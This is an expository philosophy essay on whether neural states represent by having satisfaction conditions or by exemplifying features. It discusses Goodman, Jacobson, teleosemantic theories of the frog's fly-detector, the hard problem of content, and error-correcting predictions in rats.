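# Whether neural states represent by having satisfaction conditions or by exhibiting what they represent

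## Two ways to represent something

In cognitive science, a mental representation is a state or structure inside a person, animal or machine that stands for something, usually something outside it. Researchers rely heavily on such states to explain behavior. To explain how a person hails a cab, for example, they look for something in the brain that tracks the cab, then try to work out how the brain's operations on it lead to a raised arm. Martínez (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the idea back to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking its iron or gold. The wax has the ring's shape, but it is a separate question whether the imprint can also be right or wrong about the ring. Philosophers disagree about the corresponding question for the brain.

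### A label and a sample

Suppose someone wants a record of the colour of her wall. She could write "grey" on a white card or keep a chip of the paint. In ordinary speech, both represent the wall's colour. The card does so without being grey, and it is wrong if the wall is in fact green. The chip has the colour itself. If a housemate repaints the wall another colour overnight and she then buys more paint to match the chip, she is wrong to believe that the chip still matches the wall. But the chip is the same grey as before, so the error seems to lie in how she used it.

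Nelson Goodman gave the standard account of this difference. A label denotes the things it applies to, while a sample exemplifies, which Goodman defined as "possession plus reference" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Goodman's Aesthetics*, 2005). A tailor's swatch possesses its colour, texture, size and shape, but refers only to the colour and texture, because those are the features that tailors and their customers use swatches to pick out. A grey pebble also has the colour, but it isn't a sample of anything until somebody treats it as one. In *Exemplification*, Elgin illustrates this with a naturalist pointing at a plant, which can serve as an example of goldenrod, of an indigenous species, or of a flower that makes people sneeze. Textor (2008) finds several flaws in Goodman's account and proposes to explain samples by what people communicate with them, which ties a sample even more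 closely to its users.

Samples can be criticized. A chip from a sun-bleached corner, for example, is a poor sample of the wall. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman treats the fairness of samples as a kind of rightness, which he distinguishes from truth. Goodman (1984) similarly says that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but that someone who reasons with the wrong categories will draw invalid conclusions from true premises. One could likewise say that the bleached chip is a bad thing to reason from but is not itself false. One could also say that a bad sample of the wall just is an inaccurate representation of it. Much of the dispute about the brain depends on which description is better.

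The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson thinks that when neuroscientists talk about representation, they mostly have samples in mind. In *Anxiety about the internal* (2014) she observes that a colour sample can represent the colour of her study though it is hardly *about* her study, and that a protest may represent what an administration feared would happen without being about anybody's fears. A neuroscientist made much the same point in a 2005 letter to the website AskPhilosophers, using the example of a neuron in the cortex that fires when someone is shown a bar at a particular orientation but not at others. A typical paper will report that the neuron's activity represents a bar of that orientation. The neuroscientist suspected that philosophers use "represent" in a different sense, and suggested calling the neuroscientific sense "token realization".

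### Vehicle, target, content

The *vehicle* is the physical state or structure that represents, such as the inked card, the chip or a pattern of firing. The *target* is the thing, property or domain that someone or something uses the vehicle to deal with, in this case the wall. The *content* is what the vehicle specifies about the target, which for the card is that the wall is grey. Some writers use "content" for the thing represented, but error is easier to describe if target and content stay separate. The card is wrong if its target is the wall and the wall is not grey. Calling something a vehicle also leaves open whether it has any content, which is useful when that is in dispute.

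A *type* is a kind, and a *token* is an instance of it. The word "grey" printed twice on a page is one type and two tokens. A pattern of firing that occurs on Monday and again on Tuesday is also one type with two tokens. The neuroscientist's phrase "token-realisation" refers to a particular instance of a type. The chip and the wall are two tokens of one type of colour, and if this account is right, the chip represents the wall's colour by being such a token. It is far less obvious how a neuron could be a token of the same type as a bar, since neurons have no relevant orientation of their own.

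*Satisfaction conditions* are the conditions under which a content is met. The condition is truth for beliefs, accuracy for perceptions and fulfilment for desires. A review of Karen Neander's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of the belief that it is raining in Barcelona, which is correct if and only if it is raining there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red, which is accurate. Accuracy can come in degrees, while truth is usually thought not to. Experiencing the strawberry as orange would be inaccurate, but less so than experiencing it as blue. Getting a piece of chocolate cake fulfils the desire for one.

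Fulfilment differs from truth and accuracy in what John Searle calls direction of fit, which the University of Western Ontario's *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* summarises. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken, but a desire that does not match the world need not be faulty, only unfulfilled. This matters for the brain because some of its states look more like instructions than reports. If a motor command has satisfaction conditions at all, they are presumably conditions of fulfilment.

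### Content without sentences

Neurons may have content even though they do not contain sentences. Nothing in the firing of a cell in the visual cortex corresponds to a subject, a predicate or the word "not". The cell also fails Gareth Evans's test for having concepts. Someone who can think that the wall is grey and the door is green can also think that the wall is green and the door is grey. A single cell tuned to vertical bars has no parts to recombine in this way.

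The content of a neural state may be minimal. Suppose a monkey reaches for a rod, and a group of orientation-tuned cells guides the turn of its wrist. On most trials the cells for "vertical" fire, the rod is vertical, and the monkey grasps it. On one trial the rod is horizontal, but a streak of glare sets off the same cells, and the hand closes at the wrong angle. A theorist could accurately describe the successful and failed trials alike as a burst of firing followed by a movement, but that wouldn't explain why the same firing led to different results. If the firing specified, in some minimal way, that the thing ahead was vertical, then the movement was right for a vertical rod and failed because the rod was horizontal.

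The English word "vertical" is probably too rich for the state. The cells may not distinguish a rod from a stripe or the edge of a table, and the monkey need not have the concept of an angle. Still, the state sets a condition, which the rod met on most trials and failed to meet on the last. Content that sets such a condition but is thinner than the meaning of a sentence can be called *quasi-semantic content*. Martínez gives perceptual experience and early visual processing as examples of where philosophers have looked for content that does not consist of concepts. He also lists what many theorists want from any account of representation, which suggests why they look for thin content in these cases. An account should allow for misrepresentation, for states that represent things that do not exist (as in hallucination), and for states that represent the yellow of the cab and not merely the activity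 one step earlier in the visual pathway.

*Aristotelian representations II* (Jacobson 2013) proposes to treat at least a range of cognitive successes as involving no content, aboutness or truth at all. This is a stronger claim than that neurons contain no sentences, which few people would dispute. Jacobson concedes that the project takes on "very serious theoretical debts". One of these would be to explain the monkey's failed reach.

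### Why information is not enough

A state can carry information without having any condition of correctness. The fact that the cells carry information about the rod is therefore not enough to show that they represent it and can get it wrong.

Take the rings in a tree stump. On one common definition, a state *A* indicates a state of affairs *B* when *A* makes *B* more probable:

P(*B* | *A*) > P(*B*)

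Eighty rings make it much more probable that the tree lived about eighty years, so the rings indicate the tree's age. Now suppose that the tree failed to add a ring in four years of severe drought, so it lived eighty-four years but has eighty rings. The inequality gives no reason to say that the stump misrepresents the tree's age, because it describes how ring counts and ages go together across trees in general and remains true when a particular tree is an exception. The inequality is also symmetric. Multiplying both sides by P(*A*) gives P(*A* and *B*) > P(*A*)P(*B*), which stays the same if *A* and *B* are swapped. So if ring counts indicate ages, ages also indicate ring counts, but nobody supposes that a tree's age represents its rings.

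A stricter notion of information does not help either, because it leaves no room for error. The philosopher Louise Antony, who answered the neuroscientist's letter on AskPhilosophers, drew on H. P. Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. In the first kind, spots mean measles only if they guarantee measles. If an allergy to penicillin turns out to produce the same spots, then they never meant measles, only "measles or a reaction to penicillin". Any apparent error shows that the meaning was wider than we thought, so this kind of meaning can never be false. An "occupied" sign on a lavatory door has the second kind. It can be false because it means that someone is inside even when a prankster has set it on an empty cubicle. Antony judged that the orientation-tuned neuron was more like the spots, and warned that many philosophers would therefore refuse to call its firing a representation.

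The thermometer is a slightly harder case, because thermometers do give wrong readings. One hung in direct sun may show 35 degrees when the air is at 24. Physically, it is still working normally, because the height of the column depends on the temperature of the liquid in the bulb, which really is about 35 degrees. The reading is an error because people make and hang thermometers to find out the temperature *of the air*. Without that purpose, the height of the column would still covary closely with the temperature of the liquid and loosely with that of the air, but there would be no fact about which of them it was supposed to match.

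The tree and the thermometer have no correctness conditions of their own, but people can supply them. A forester who counts rings to learn a tree's age, for example, can be misled by a dry decade. Nothing in the tree reads the rings, as Martínez remarks, so they represent nothing *to the tree*. The rings could be said to represent the age correctly under normal conditions, with no drought or fire, but somebody would have to decide which conditions are normal. If scientists decide this for a patch of visual cortex, they have a theory of what the activity represents for scientists, whereas most philosophers wanted a theory of what it represents for the animal.

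### The question and four answers

When researchers describe a neural state as representing something, is there a way the world has to be for that state to be correct, or has to become for it to be fulfilled? If there is, does that condition depend on what the state does in the animal or on how the researchers choose to describe it? There are four main answers.

- Neural representations have satisfaction conditions, which they owe to their causal links with the world and their biological functions.
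- Neural representations exhibit what they represent, by being instances or samples of it, and have no satisfaction conditions.
- Neural representations have accuracy conditions because of the structure they exhibit, much as a map does when a traveller steers by it.
- The content of a neural representation is a description that the theorist supplies in order to make sense of what the state does.

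The monkey's failed reach shows how the views differ. Someone who grounds content in biological function would say that the cells misrepresented the rod, because their function is to fire for vertical things. Jacobson could say that nothing in the visual cortex was false, and that the cells realised a pattern that vertical rods usually cause but that was no use on this occasion. Jacobson could add that if anything was false, it was a belief that the monkey formed later, assuming monkeys form such beliefs. Frances Egan has defended a version of the view that theorists supply the content. On a view like hers, talk of misrepresentation is a helpful way for a scientist to present what happened. "Vertical rod" and "elongated patch of contrast" might both fit the recordings, and a scientist would choose between them for the reader's convenience.

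The answer that starts from structure explains less about any single cell. Its defenders usually have in mind what *Neural Representations Unobserved* describes as map-like or model-like structures in the brain that resemble what they represent, so they would look at how the whole population of cells is organised. A reader named Dan defended the basic idea to Jacobson in the comments under *Anxiety about the internal*. She had written that similarity does not supply true-or-false satisfaction conditions. Dan agreed about truth but not about accuracy. If the target is a particular type of aeroplane, a toddler's blocky toy is a less accurate model of it than a hobbyist's detailed one. No point on this scale separates false models from true ones, but each model can match the aeroplane better or worse, and that looks like content in the modern sense. The example is good, but it assumes that something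 has already fixed which aeroplane is the target and which features of the model count.

The answer may differ between neural states. In her reply to Dan, Jacobson said she would rather bring truth in at a later stage, with beliefs and similar cognitive states, so her view of the mind as a whole is already mixed. In another mixed view, early visual responses might work as samples, while the brain's maps of space have accuracy conditions and motor commands have conditions of fulfilment. If so, an argument that succeeds for one part of the brain may establish very little about another, and the hard cases have to be examined individually.

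People in this debate are not always asking the same question. Jacobson describes her project as "descriptive at bottom". She wants to know what neuroscientists mean when they call a state a representation. Dan asked whether neuroscientists might use the word in several ways without distinguishing them, which is a fair worry about any project of this kind. But even a clear finding about usage would not settle how the states themselves represent. Neuroscientists could use "represents" only in the sense in which a chip represents a colour, and the states they study could still have accuracy conditions that nobody in the laboratory had reason to mention.

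## How a neural state could have satisfaction conditions

### The argument from error

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost any small, dark thing that moves past it. Usually the thing is a fly. If an experimenter tosses a dark pellet past instead, the frog snaps at that too and gets nothing to eat. It is tempting to say that some state of the frog's visual system was right about the fly and wrong about the pellet. The main argument that neural states have content builds on cases like this:

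1. Animals make mistakes.
2. When an animal makes a mistake, one of its inner states has failed to meet a standard.
3. That standard is a satisfaction condition.

If all of this is true, some inner states of animals have satisfaction conditions, whether or not the animals have a language.

Hardly anyone denies that animals make mistakes, but the argument needs mistakes by the animal's own standard. Some failures are only bad luck, as when a gust of wind makes a frog's tongue miss. Others are mistakes only by somebody else's standard. Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, starts with the example of Herbert, one of Rodney Brooks's robots, which collected empty soda cans from offices without any inner representation of the world. If Herbert had picked up a full can, people would have called that a mistake, but only because they knew what Brooks wanted the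 robot to do.

It is less obvious that an inner state has failed. Perhaps only the snap failed, because it brought in no food. As with the monkey that reached for the rod, the reason for thinking that a state failed too is that this would explain why the same firing sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure. This is an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof, so someone who can explain the frog's behavior equally well in terms of pellets, firing and tongues need not accept it.

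The last step of the argument is the hardest, because something can fail to meet a standard without being false, as a heart does when it pumps too weakly. The frog's state has a satisfaction condition only if it specifies some way for the world to be, such as there being a fly in front of the frog. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain what determines that condition.

### Flies, pellets and causes

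If a neural state means whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) calls this view the crude causal theory. On this theory, the frog's state, R, represents that a fly is present if and only if a fly causes every occurrence of R. But pellets cause R too, so R means "fly or pellet", and a pellet makes it correct. Each apparent error just widens the content, as with the spots that meant only "measles or a reaction to penicillin". Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*.

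Moving from causes to probabilities doesn't help. Suppose that R means whatever it makes most probable. A disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts:

P(fly or eagle | R) ≥ P(fly | R)

So "fly or eagle" is at least as good a candidate for what the frog's state represents as "fly", even if eagles rarely turn up. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, raise this problem about the frog and think it matters for working scientists. When neuroscientists define "representation", they often mean only that a state correlates with a stimulus or is caused by it.

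Philosophers have tried to separate the causes that fix content from the rest. One idea is to count only what causes R under normal conditions. This excludes hallucinogens and electrodes, but not the pellet, which the frog sees in good light with a healthy brain. It also doesn't exclude the image on the frog's retina, which helps to cause R under normal conditions.

Fred Dretske suggested in 1981 that a state gets its content during a period of learning. If a young animal learns to go into some state in response to flies, and pellets trigger that state only later, then its responses to pellets are errors. Fodor replied that a pellet would also have triggered the state on the last day of training, if one had come by, so the animal learned to respond to flies or pellets just as much as it learned to respond to flies. Saying that the animal's teacher had flies in mind would explain the animal's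 content by appealing to the teacher's.

Fodor proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Foxes can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can, and the reverse is not true. But this seems to give the wrong answer for the frog. If all flies turned white, they would stop setting off R while dark pellets would still set it off, so the pellets' ability to do so doesn't depend on the flies'. Both depend on a pattern of light on the retina, so on Fodor's test R looks more like a representation of that pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes essentially this objection using dogs, and adds that an electrode could presumably trigger a thought of dogs whether or not dogs could.

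### What the frog's state is for

*Teleosemantics* adds biological function to the story. On the version of function that most of its defenders use, the function of an organ is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Someone's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from secreting any. So functions provide a standard that an item can fail to meet, and they do it without a designer or a teacher. (They also depend on history, so an exact duplicate of a frog that came into existence by accident would have no functions and, on most of these theories, no content.)

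Dretske later used functions to repair his theory. He defined indication so strictly that it can't be false, so if a state indicates a fly, there is a fly. But a state can have the *function* of indicating flies and fail to perform it, and then it misrepresents. Dretske himself immediately found a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but work perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history seems to support either description.

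Ruth Millikan would derive R's content from how the frog uses R. The visual system produces R, and the machinery that controls the tongue consumes it. Selection favoured that machinery because it fed ancestral frogs. On her account, R's content is the condition that had to hold when R occurred for the machinery to feed them in the usual way. There had to be food where R occurred, so R means that there is frog food here now. R can have this content even if many Rs occur without food, as long as the two went together often enough to benefit ancestral frogs.

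Karen Neander looks at how the frog produces R. In her basic formula, R has the content *there's C* if and only if the sensory system has the function of producing R in response to C, and in virtue of its being C. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. They respond to small, dark, moving things, and on her account that is what R means. They also respond to light, but Neander excludes light from R's content because the frog responds to the object *by* responding to the light, not the other way round.

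There are other candidates. Manolo Martínez has argued for something like "fly", on the grounds that the kind of thing a fly is explains why smallness, darkness, motion and food keep turning up together. The proposals give different verdicts on the same four events:

| Content of R | A fly | A small, dark, edible beetle in motion | A dark pellet in motion | An experimenter's hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
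| Fly | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Frog food | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| Whatever causes R | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus really do try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and Neander can count these as misrepresentations. But she can't say the same of the healthy frog that swallows a pellet. On her theory, R's satisfaction condition is met, because the pellet is small, dark and moving. The frog makes a mistake in eating something useless, but none of its visual states is wrong. So Neander, a leading defender of content, has to reject the argument from error in the case that makes it attractive, and defend content on other grounds.

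Neander prefers her content because it fits the science. In explanations of vision, the brain usually represents an object's surface before anything else about it, and "food" skips this step. Millikan's theory might also make the content absurdly specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing behind it, so perhaps R means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that R could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to some sign of infections and crows, which it isn't. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the sort of consideration that led Neander to reject "food".

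Neander's theory has its own problem with causes. Martínez, in a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, points out that what counts as *the* cause varies with context. In some contexts it is fair to say that the visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and colleagues, whose 1959 work is the basis for the example, described their finding as a system for detecting a bug within reach. Martínez also doubts that Neander can exclude light from the content. If a causal chain runs from the bug through the light to a neuron, it follows from information theory that the neuron carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug.

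The dispute continues. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) criticizes theorists for relying on their intuitions about the frog and proposes an empirical test instead. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that nobody has yet dealt with the problem satisfactorily, and Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, offers another version of teleosemantics. Bergman (2021) thinks the frog's state may have no unique content, but that this is closer to ordinary vagueness than to having no meaning.

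This seems right if R has content at all. Every candidate except "whatever causes R" makes the hand an error, so R could have a condition that definitely excludes hands but is indefinite about pellets. The rival accounts agree that R has content because they are all versions of teleosemantics, not because each reached that conclusion independently.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that R has any content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that "basic" minds, which seem to include those of animals and of people when they are not using language, have no states that can be true or false. Miłkowski's *The Hard Problem of Content* (2015) reconstructs their main argument. According to this argument, a scientific account of the mind may start only from information as *covariance*, where one state of affairs carries information about another if the two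 vary together lawfully, or at least reliably. Covariance is not content, so theories of the mind "cannot simply help themselves to the notion of information-as-content", because that is what they were meant to explain. Getting from covariance to content is the *hard problem of content*, and Hutto and Myin think that nothing in a simple nervous system solves it.

Miłkowski agrees that covariance isn't content, but says almost nobody thought it was. Unlike representation, covariance is symmetrical. More importantly, it holds only between things that exist, so if content were just covariance, nothing could represent what isn't there. He thinks Dretske's appeal to function solved this problem in principle decades ago. When someone with a visual impairment hallucinates bizarre figures, nothing in the room corresponds to the firing in the visual pathway, so the firing indicates no figure. But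 it still has the function of indicating what is in the scene, so it has content, though that content is false.

This works against the claim that there is only covariance to appeal to, but it is less convincing as a complete solution. Hutto and Myin could accept that the pathway has a function and failed to perform it, and still ask why the failure amounts to *falsehood*, since a failing heart also has a function and its failure isn't a falsehood. Miłkowski answers that indication already has the form of a statement, since to indicate is to indicate that some object has some property, and a state with the function of indicating inherits this form. But a tree stump also indicates that the tree has a certain age. In that case the form of a statement belongs to our description of the stump, and it isn't clear that adding a function would give that form to the stump itself, or to a brain state.

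Miłkowski also argues from language. Hutto and Myin accept that sentences are true or false, although nobody has a complete theory of truth for any natural language. He says that if they can assume truth for sentences without such a theory, they should let others assume it for mental states. Otherwise they should deny truth everywhere, and then they can't claim that their own view is true. This argument shows that the lack of a complete theory is a bad reason to deny content, but not that frogs have any. We know that sentences can be false partly because speakers correct one another, and the frog's visual system needs something that plays a similar part.

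### Prediction and correction

A mechanism that corrects itself is an obvious candidate. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, argues that a state has satisfaction conditions if it helps to control what an animal does and the animal can itself detect that the state is in error. His main example is a rat finding its way through a maze. The rat's hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which normally fires when the rat is in a particular place. On the account of the neuroscience that Miłkowski relies on, it goes roughly like this:

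1. The rat stops at a difficult point in the maze, and its place cells fire for places up to about a metre ahead, which the rat would usually reach within a few seconds.
2. The ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, evaluates the outcome of taking that path, given what the rat currently wants.
3. The rat takes a path.
4. The ventral striatum compares the reward the rat expected with the reward it got.
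5. If they differ, an error signal changes the rat's later expectations and choices.

The firing in the first step is an expectation about what lies ahead, and the rat's own brain can detect that it was wrong, so nobody outside the rat has to supply the standard. Miłkowski acknowledges gaps in the evidence, particularly that researchers knew little about how expectations become linked to particular actions, and he allows that the real organisation may be different. But his argument only needs some mechanism of this kind.

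Simpler devices such as mouse traps don't qualify. A mouse trap has no part that registers whether it has closed on a mouse or someone's finger. The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, comes closer to qualifying. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls rise and reduce the flow of steam, and as it slows down, they sink and increase it. This is feedback, but the governor responds only to the current speed and never compares an earlier output with its result. Checking for errors isn't enough on its own, since a robot might scan its data for accidental changes without the data being about anything. Miłkowski therefore also requires that a full explanation of the mechanism mention a target and the features that the mechanism attributes to it.

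Miłkowski's account is stricter than teleosemantics alone. If nothing in a frog's brain registers that the pellet was no good, R has no satisfaction condition on this account, whatever natural selection favoured R for.

### Is a mismatch enough?

In the rat, the comparison is between two things in the brain. Suppose that the rat expects a reward of size *V* and gets one of size *r*. The error is

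δ = *r* − *V*

If *V* is 0.8 and the rat finds nothing, δ is −0.8, whether the rat expected chocolate at the end of the left arm or water at the end of the right. Some kinds of learning use only stored values like *V*, with no model of what will happen or where. A mechanism that learns this way can detect a mismatch, but its expectation seems to mean at most "about this much reward is coming". Miłkowski accepts that the case for rich content is stronger when the animal has a model. But then the chocolate and the left arm get into the content through the model, and detecting a mismatch doesn't explain how they do.

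A prediction can also be false when there is no mismatch. If two mazes have the same layout, and both have chocolate at the end of the left arm, a rat that mistakes one for the other will turn left and find its chocolate. δ will be zero, although the rat was wrong about where it was. And if the chocolate is there but the rat's mouth is numb, there will be an error signal, although the rat was right about the chocolate. Miłkowski says that a rat may misrepresent its location without noticing. So he must mean that a state has a satisfaction condition if it belongs to a system that can detect *some* of its errors, not that a prediction is false exactly when the brain detects a mismatch. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it leaves open what makes the undetected cases errors.

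Miłkowski considers the objection that comparing signals is a purely formal process that involves no meaning. He replies that reward signals matter biologically. A thirsty animal that correctly predicted it would die without water would have no prediction error, but real rats look for water. We explain a rat's behavior in the maze by saying that it is learning to find liquid chocolate, which an account of signals passing between two brain regions would leave out. This is a good reply, but it brings back biological function and the frog's problem. A rat's reward system evolved because food nourished its ancestors, but the system responds to tastes, so the rat's expectation could be of chocolate, of calories, or of a certain signal from the tongue.

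So Miłkowski explains why a state counts as a representation *for the animal* better than he explains what it represents. This is still progress on the hard problem, because the system treats some of its own states as things to revise.

Someone who thinks neural states work like paint chips could accept all of this and still deny that any of the states is false. A chip can fail to match a repainted wall without being false, and perhaps the rat's brain likewise just detects that two patterns differ. The best reply is that the rat's expectation, unlike a chip in a drawer, concerns this maze and the next few seconds, and makes the rat go left. If that is what makes the expectation false when the chocolate is missing, then its use in steering the rat determines its satisfaction condition, and the mismatch is only how the rat finds out that the condition wasn't met.

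## Representing by being an instance

Jacobson thinks that a state of the rat's brain can represent the maze without being true or false of it. She has argued since 2003 that philosophers overlook a kind of representation that works by displaying or instantiating features, as a paint chip does. She developed the view in her book *Keeping the World in Mind* (2013) and defended it against readers in four posts on the Brains Blog in 2014. She makes three claims, which are easy to run together:

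- The word "representation" is ambiguous. In one sense representations have content, and in the other they don't.
- Much of cognitive neuroscience uses the sense without content.
- Philosophical accounts of how the states in question get their content are either false or poorly motivated.

Someone could accept that the word is ambiguous and still think that neuroscientists nearly always use it to attribute content. They could also accept Jacobson's claim about how neuroscientists use the word and still think that the states neuroscientists study have content. The claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. A few everyday examples, such as the chip and the card, are enough to show that the word is ambiguous, but how neuroscientists use it is an empirical question about a very large literature.

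### Fodorian and Aristotelian representations

Jacobson calls representations with content *Fodorian*, after Jerry Fodor, who proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner language. Jacobson (2013), in *From fodorian to Aristotelian representations*, traces part of this idea to Alan Turing's theory of computation. A digital computer processes symbols by following rules, which makes it easy to think of the mind as a computer whose symbols mean things. On this view, someone who believes that it is raining has an inner symbol that means that it is raining, and her belief is true if it is raining. A representation can also be Fodorian without belonging to an inner language. The frog's state R would be Fodorian on Millikan's theory or on Neander's, and neither requires frogs to have a language.

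*Aristotelian* representations have no content. To represent something in this sense, Jacobson writes in *Anxiety about the internal*, is "to realize it, exemplify it or even copy it". One of her examples in *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas* (Jacobson 2014) is sharing someone's pain. If I mirror your pain, I don't get a state that is about your pain. I get some pain of my own, which is at least a little like yours. (The name reflects her reading of Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume.)

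In the same post she points out an inference that works for examples but not for thoughts. If John has an example of a red sports car, he has something red, but if he is thinking about a red sports car, it doesn't follow that his thought is red. As a rough test, a state that represents something in the Aristotelian sense should itself have the feature it represents.

The mirrored pain passes this test, but the orientation-tuned neuron doesn't in any obvious way, since nobody would infer from "this firing represents a vertical bar" that the firing is vertical. Jacobson therefore needs a looser sense in which a brain state can have something in common with a bar. In *Regarding representations* (Jacobson 2013), she says that the patterns in the world and the brain are the same if, given the right empirical rules, one could derive a description of the effect in the brain from a description of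 its cause in the environment, and vice versa. It is hard to say whether this amounts to sharing a property, but she fairly clearly wants it to provide a picture of the mind as "permeable to the world" (*Human Errors and My Errata*, Jacobson 2014). In *Concepts* (Jacobson 2013), she similarly describes mental states as absorbing the world instead of being about it.

Realising, exemplifying and copying differ. A grey pebble realises greyness even if nobody ever sees it. It doesn't copy greyness, because a copy needs an original that helped to bring it about, and it doesn't exemplify greyness in Goodman's sense, because it doesn't refer to anything. Jacobson uses the three verbs fairly interchangeably, but some objections to her view are much stronger against one of these relations than against another.

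### What would follow for theories of content

Jacobson's criticism of theories of content draws on her claim about usage. Many philosophers have reasoned more or less like this:

1. Neuroscientists successfully explain behavior by appealing to representations.
2. Representations have content.
3. So neural states have content, and there should be a theory of how they get it.

If by "representations" the neuroscientists mean states that exhibit features, then the word changes meaning between the first and second steps, and the argument fails. A theory of content developed because neuroscience seemed to need one would then be poorly motivated.

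If the theory's author offers it as an account of what neuroscientists call representations, and those have no content, then the theory is false. But if she claims only that the frog's visual system can be wrong about flies, facts about how neuroscientists use the word "represents" can't refute her.

Jacobson also has an objection to theories of content that would apply even if every neuroscientist used "represent" exactly as philosophers do. In *Actions, emotions and beliefs, part I* (Jacobson 2013), she allows that talking about what a neural signal is saying may be a useful heuristic. But she thinks that scientists need a justification for talking this way, and that current theories of content can't provide one, mainly because the facts that are supposed to fix content seem to play no causal role in the brain.

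Philosophers have often distinguished cognitive neuroscience from behaviorism by saying that cognitive neuroscientists appeal to inner representations with content. Jacobson thinks that if her claim about usage is right, philosophers would also have to give up this way of distinguishing them. A science of Aristotelian representations would still differ from behaviorism because it would study inner states and what the brain does with them.

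### Goals as recurrent patterns

Goals seem to be a problem for Jacobson's account, because a goal is usually something that hasn't happened yet. Someone can want chocolate cake when there is none around, and it isn't obvious what her brain would then be sampling or copying.

Jacobson takes her account of goals from the neuroscientist Read Montague. In a 2007 passage that she quotes in *Anxiety about the internal*, Montague says that recurrent patterns of activity represent goals, and that these patterns are stable for some time and distinguishable from the brain's background activity. He places them in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Jacobson comments, "Goals realized in the brain are recurrent patterns." On her reading, the pattern is an occurrence of a goal, not a description of one. If the same pattern appears in someone's brain on Monday, persists for a while, and appears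 again on Tuesday, that person has had two tokens of one type of goal.

This reading would dissolve a dispute between the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and cognitive scientists. Dreyfus held that people absorbed in a familiar activity need not represent their goals, whereas cognitive scientists insist that there must be representations of goals. Jacobson suggests that both could be right, because Dreyfus denies that there is a Fodorian representation and the scientists assert that there is an Aristotelian one.

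Montague's description fits her reading, but it would fit a Fodorian reading equally well. A pattern in someone's prefrontal cortex could have the content *that I eat some cake* and still recur, last for a while and stand out from the background. Montague describes the vehicle of the goal and leaves open whether that vehicle has any content.

Jacobson's reading also changes what the pattern represents. If it represents the *goal*, by being one, then we still need an explanation of what makes it a goal of getting cake. Perhaps cake, and not soup, fulfils the person's desire because of what she does, such as ending her search once she has eaten some, or because of what she would say if asked. Jacobson would probably accept an answer like this. She says that if desires must have contents, then a desire that reduces to neural mechanisms is arguably not a desire at all, and she thinks that people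 who explain an action by a desire are often placing the agent among social norms, not describing the causes in her brain. Her position is consistent, but it means that neuroscientists who find a "representation of a goal" have found much less than that phrase suggests.

### What is the swatch a sample of?

A tailor's swatch has a size and a weight as well as a colour and a texture, but on Goodman's account it is a sample only of the properties it refers to. According to Jacobson, Goodman reasons that a sample can be a sample of indefinitely many things, so there has to be a symbol system that could specify which ones, as the customs of the trade do for swatches.

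No custom determines which property a burst of firing in the visual cortex is a sample of. The burst has a rate, a duration and a location, and it uses a certain amount of energy. It shares each of these properties with many other things. If it is a sample of only one of them, something has to single that one out, and if the burst does so by referring to it, then representing by being an instance still depends on aboutness.

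Something can refer without being true or false, as the name "Paris" does. A swatch can likewise refer to its own greyness without representing anything else as grey. So someone could reasonably hold that neural states exemplify in Goodman's full sense but have no satisfaction conditions. Jacobson doesn't hold this view, because she wants to explain a range of cognitive successes without appealing to aboutness or truth.

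Jacobson recognises this difficulty, which she calls the problem of individuation, and adds a second form of it. A burst of dopamine may reliably accompany chocolate cake, but it doesn't specify *this* piece of cake, whereas the content of a desire can. For example, a person offered two identical slices may want the one that nobody else has touched. If the only relevant thing in her brain is a pattern that accompanies slices of cake, it fits both slices equally well and doesn't specify the one she wants.

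She doesn't answer either form of the problem in the post, and refers readers to her paper responding to work by Hutto and Glenda Satne on the natural origins of content. But her posts suggest two ways she could reply.

One option is to appeal to causes. Jacobson says that a neural response has a value for each feature of the stimulus that the system causally registers. When a signet ring is pressed into wax, the wax gets its shape from the ring, but it would have had the same colour and almost the same weight without it. So the imprint copies the ring's shape but not its colour, without anyone having to refer to anything. In the same way, a burst of firing would be a sample of only those features of the world that it depends on. This deals well with irrelevant properties, such as the energy the burst uses, and gives Jacobson a good reason to prefer copying to exemplifying.

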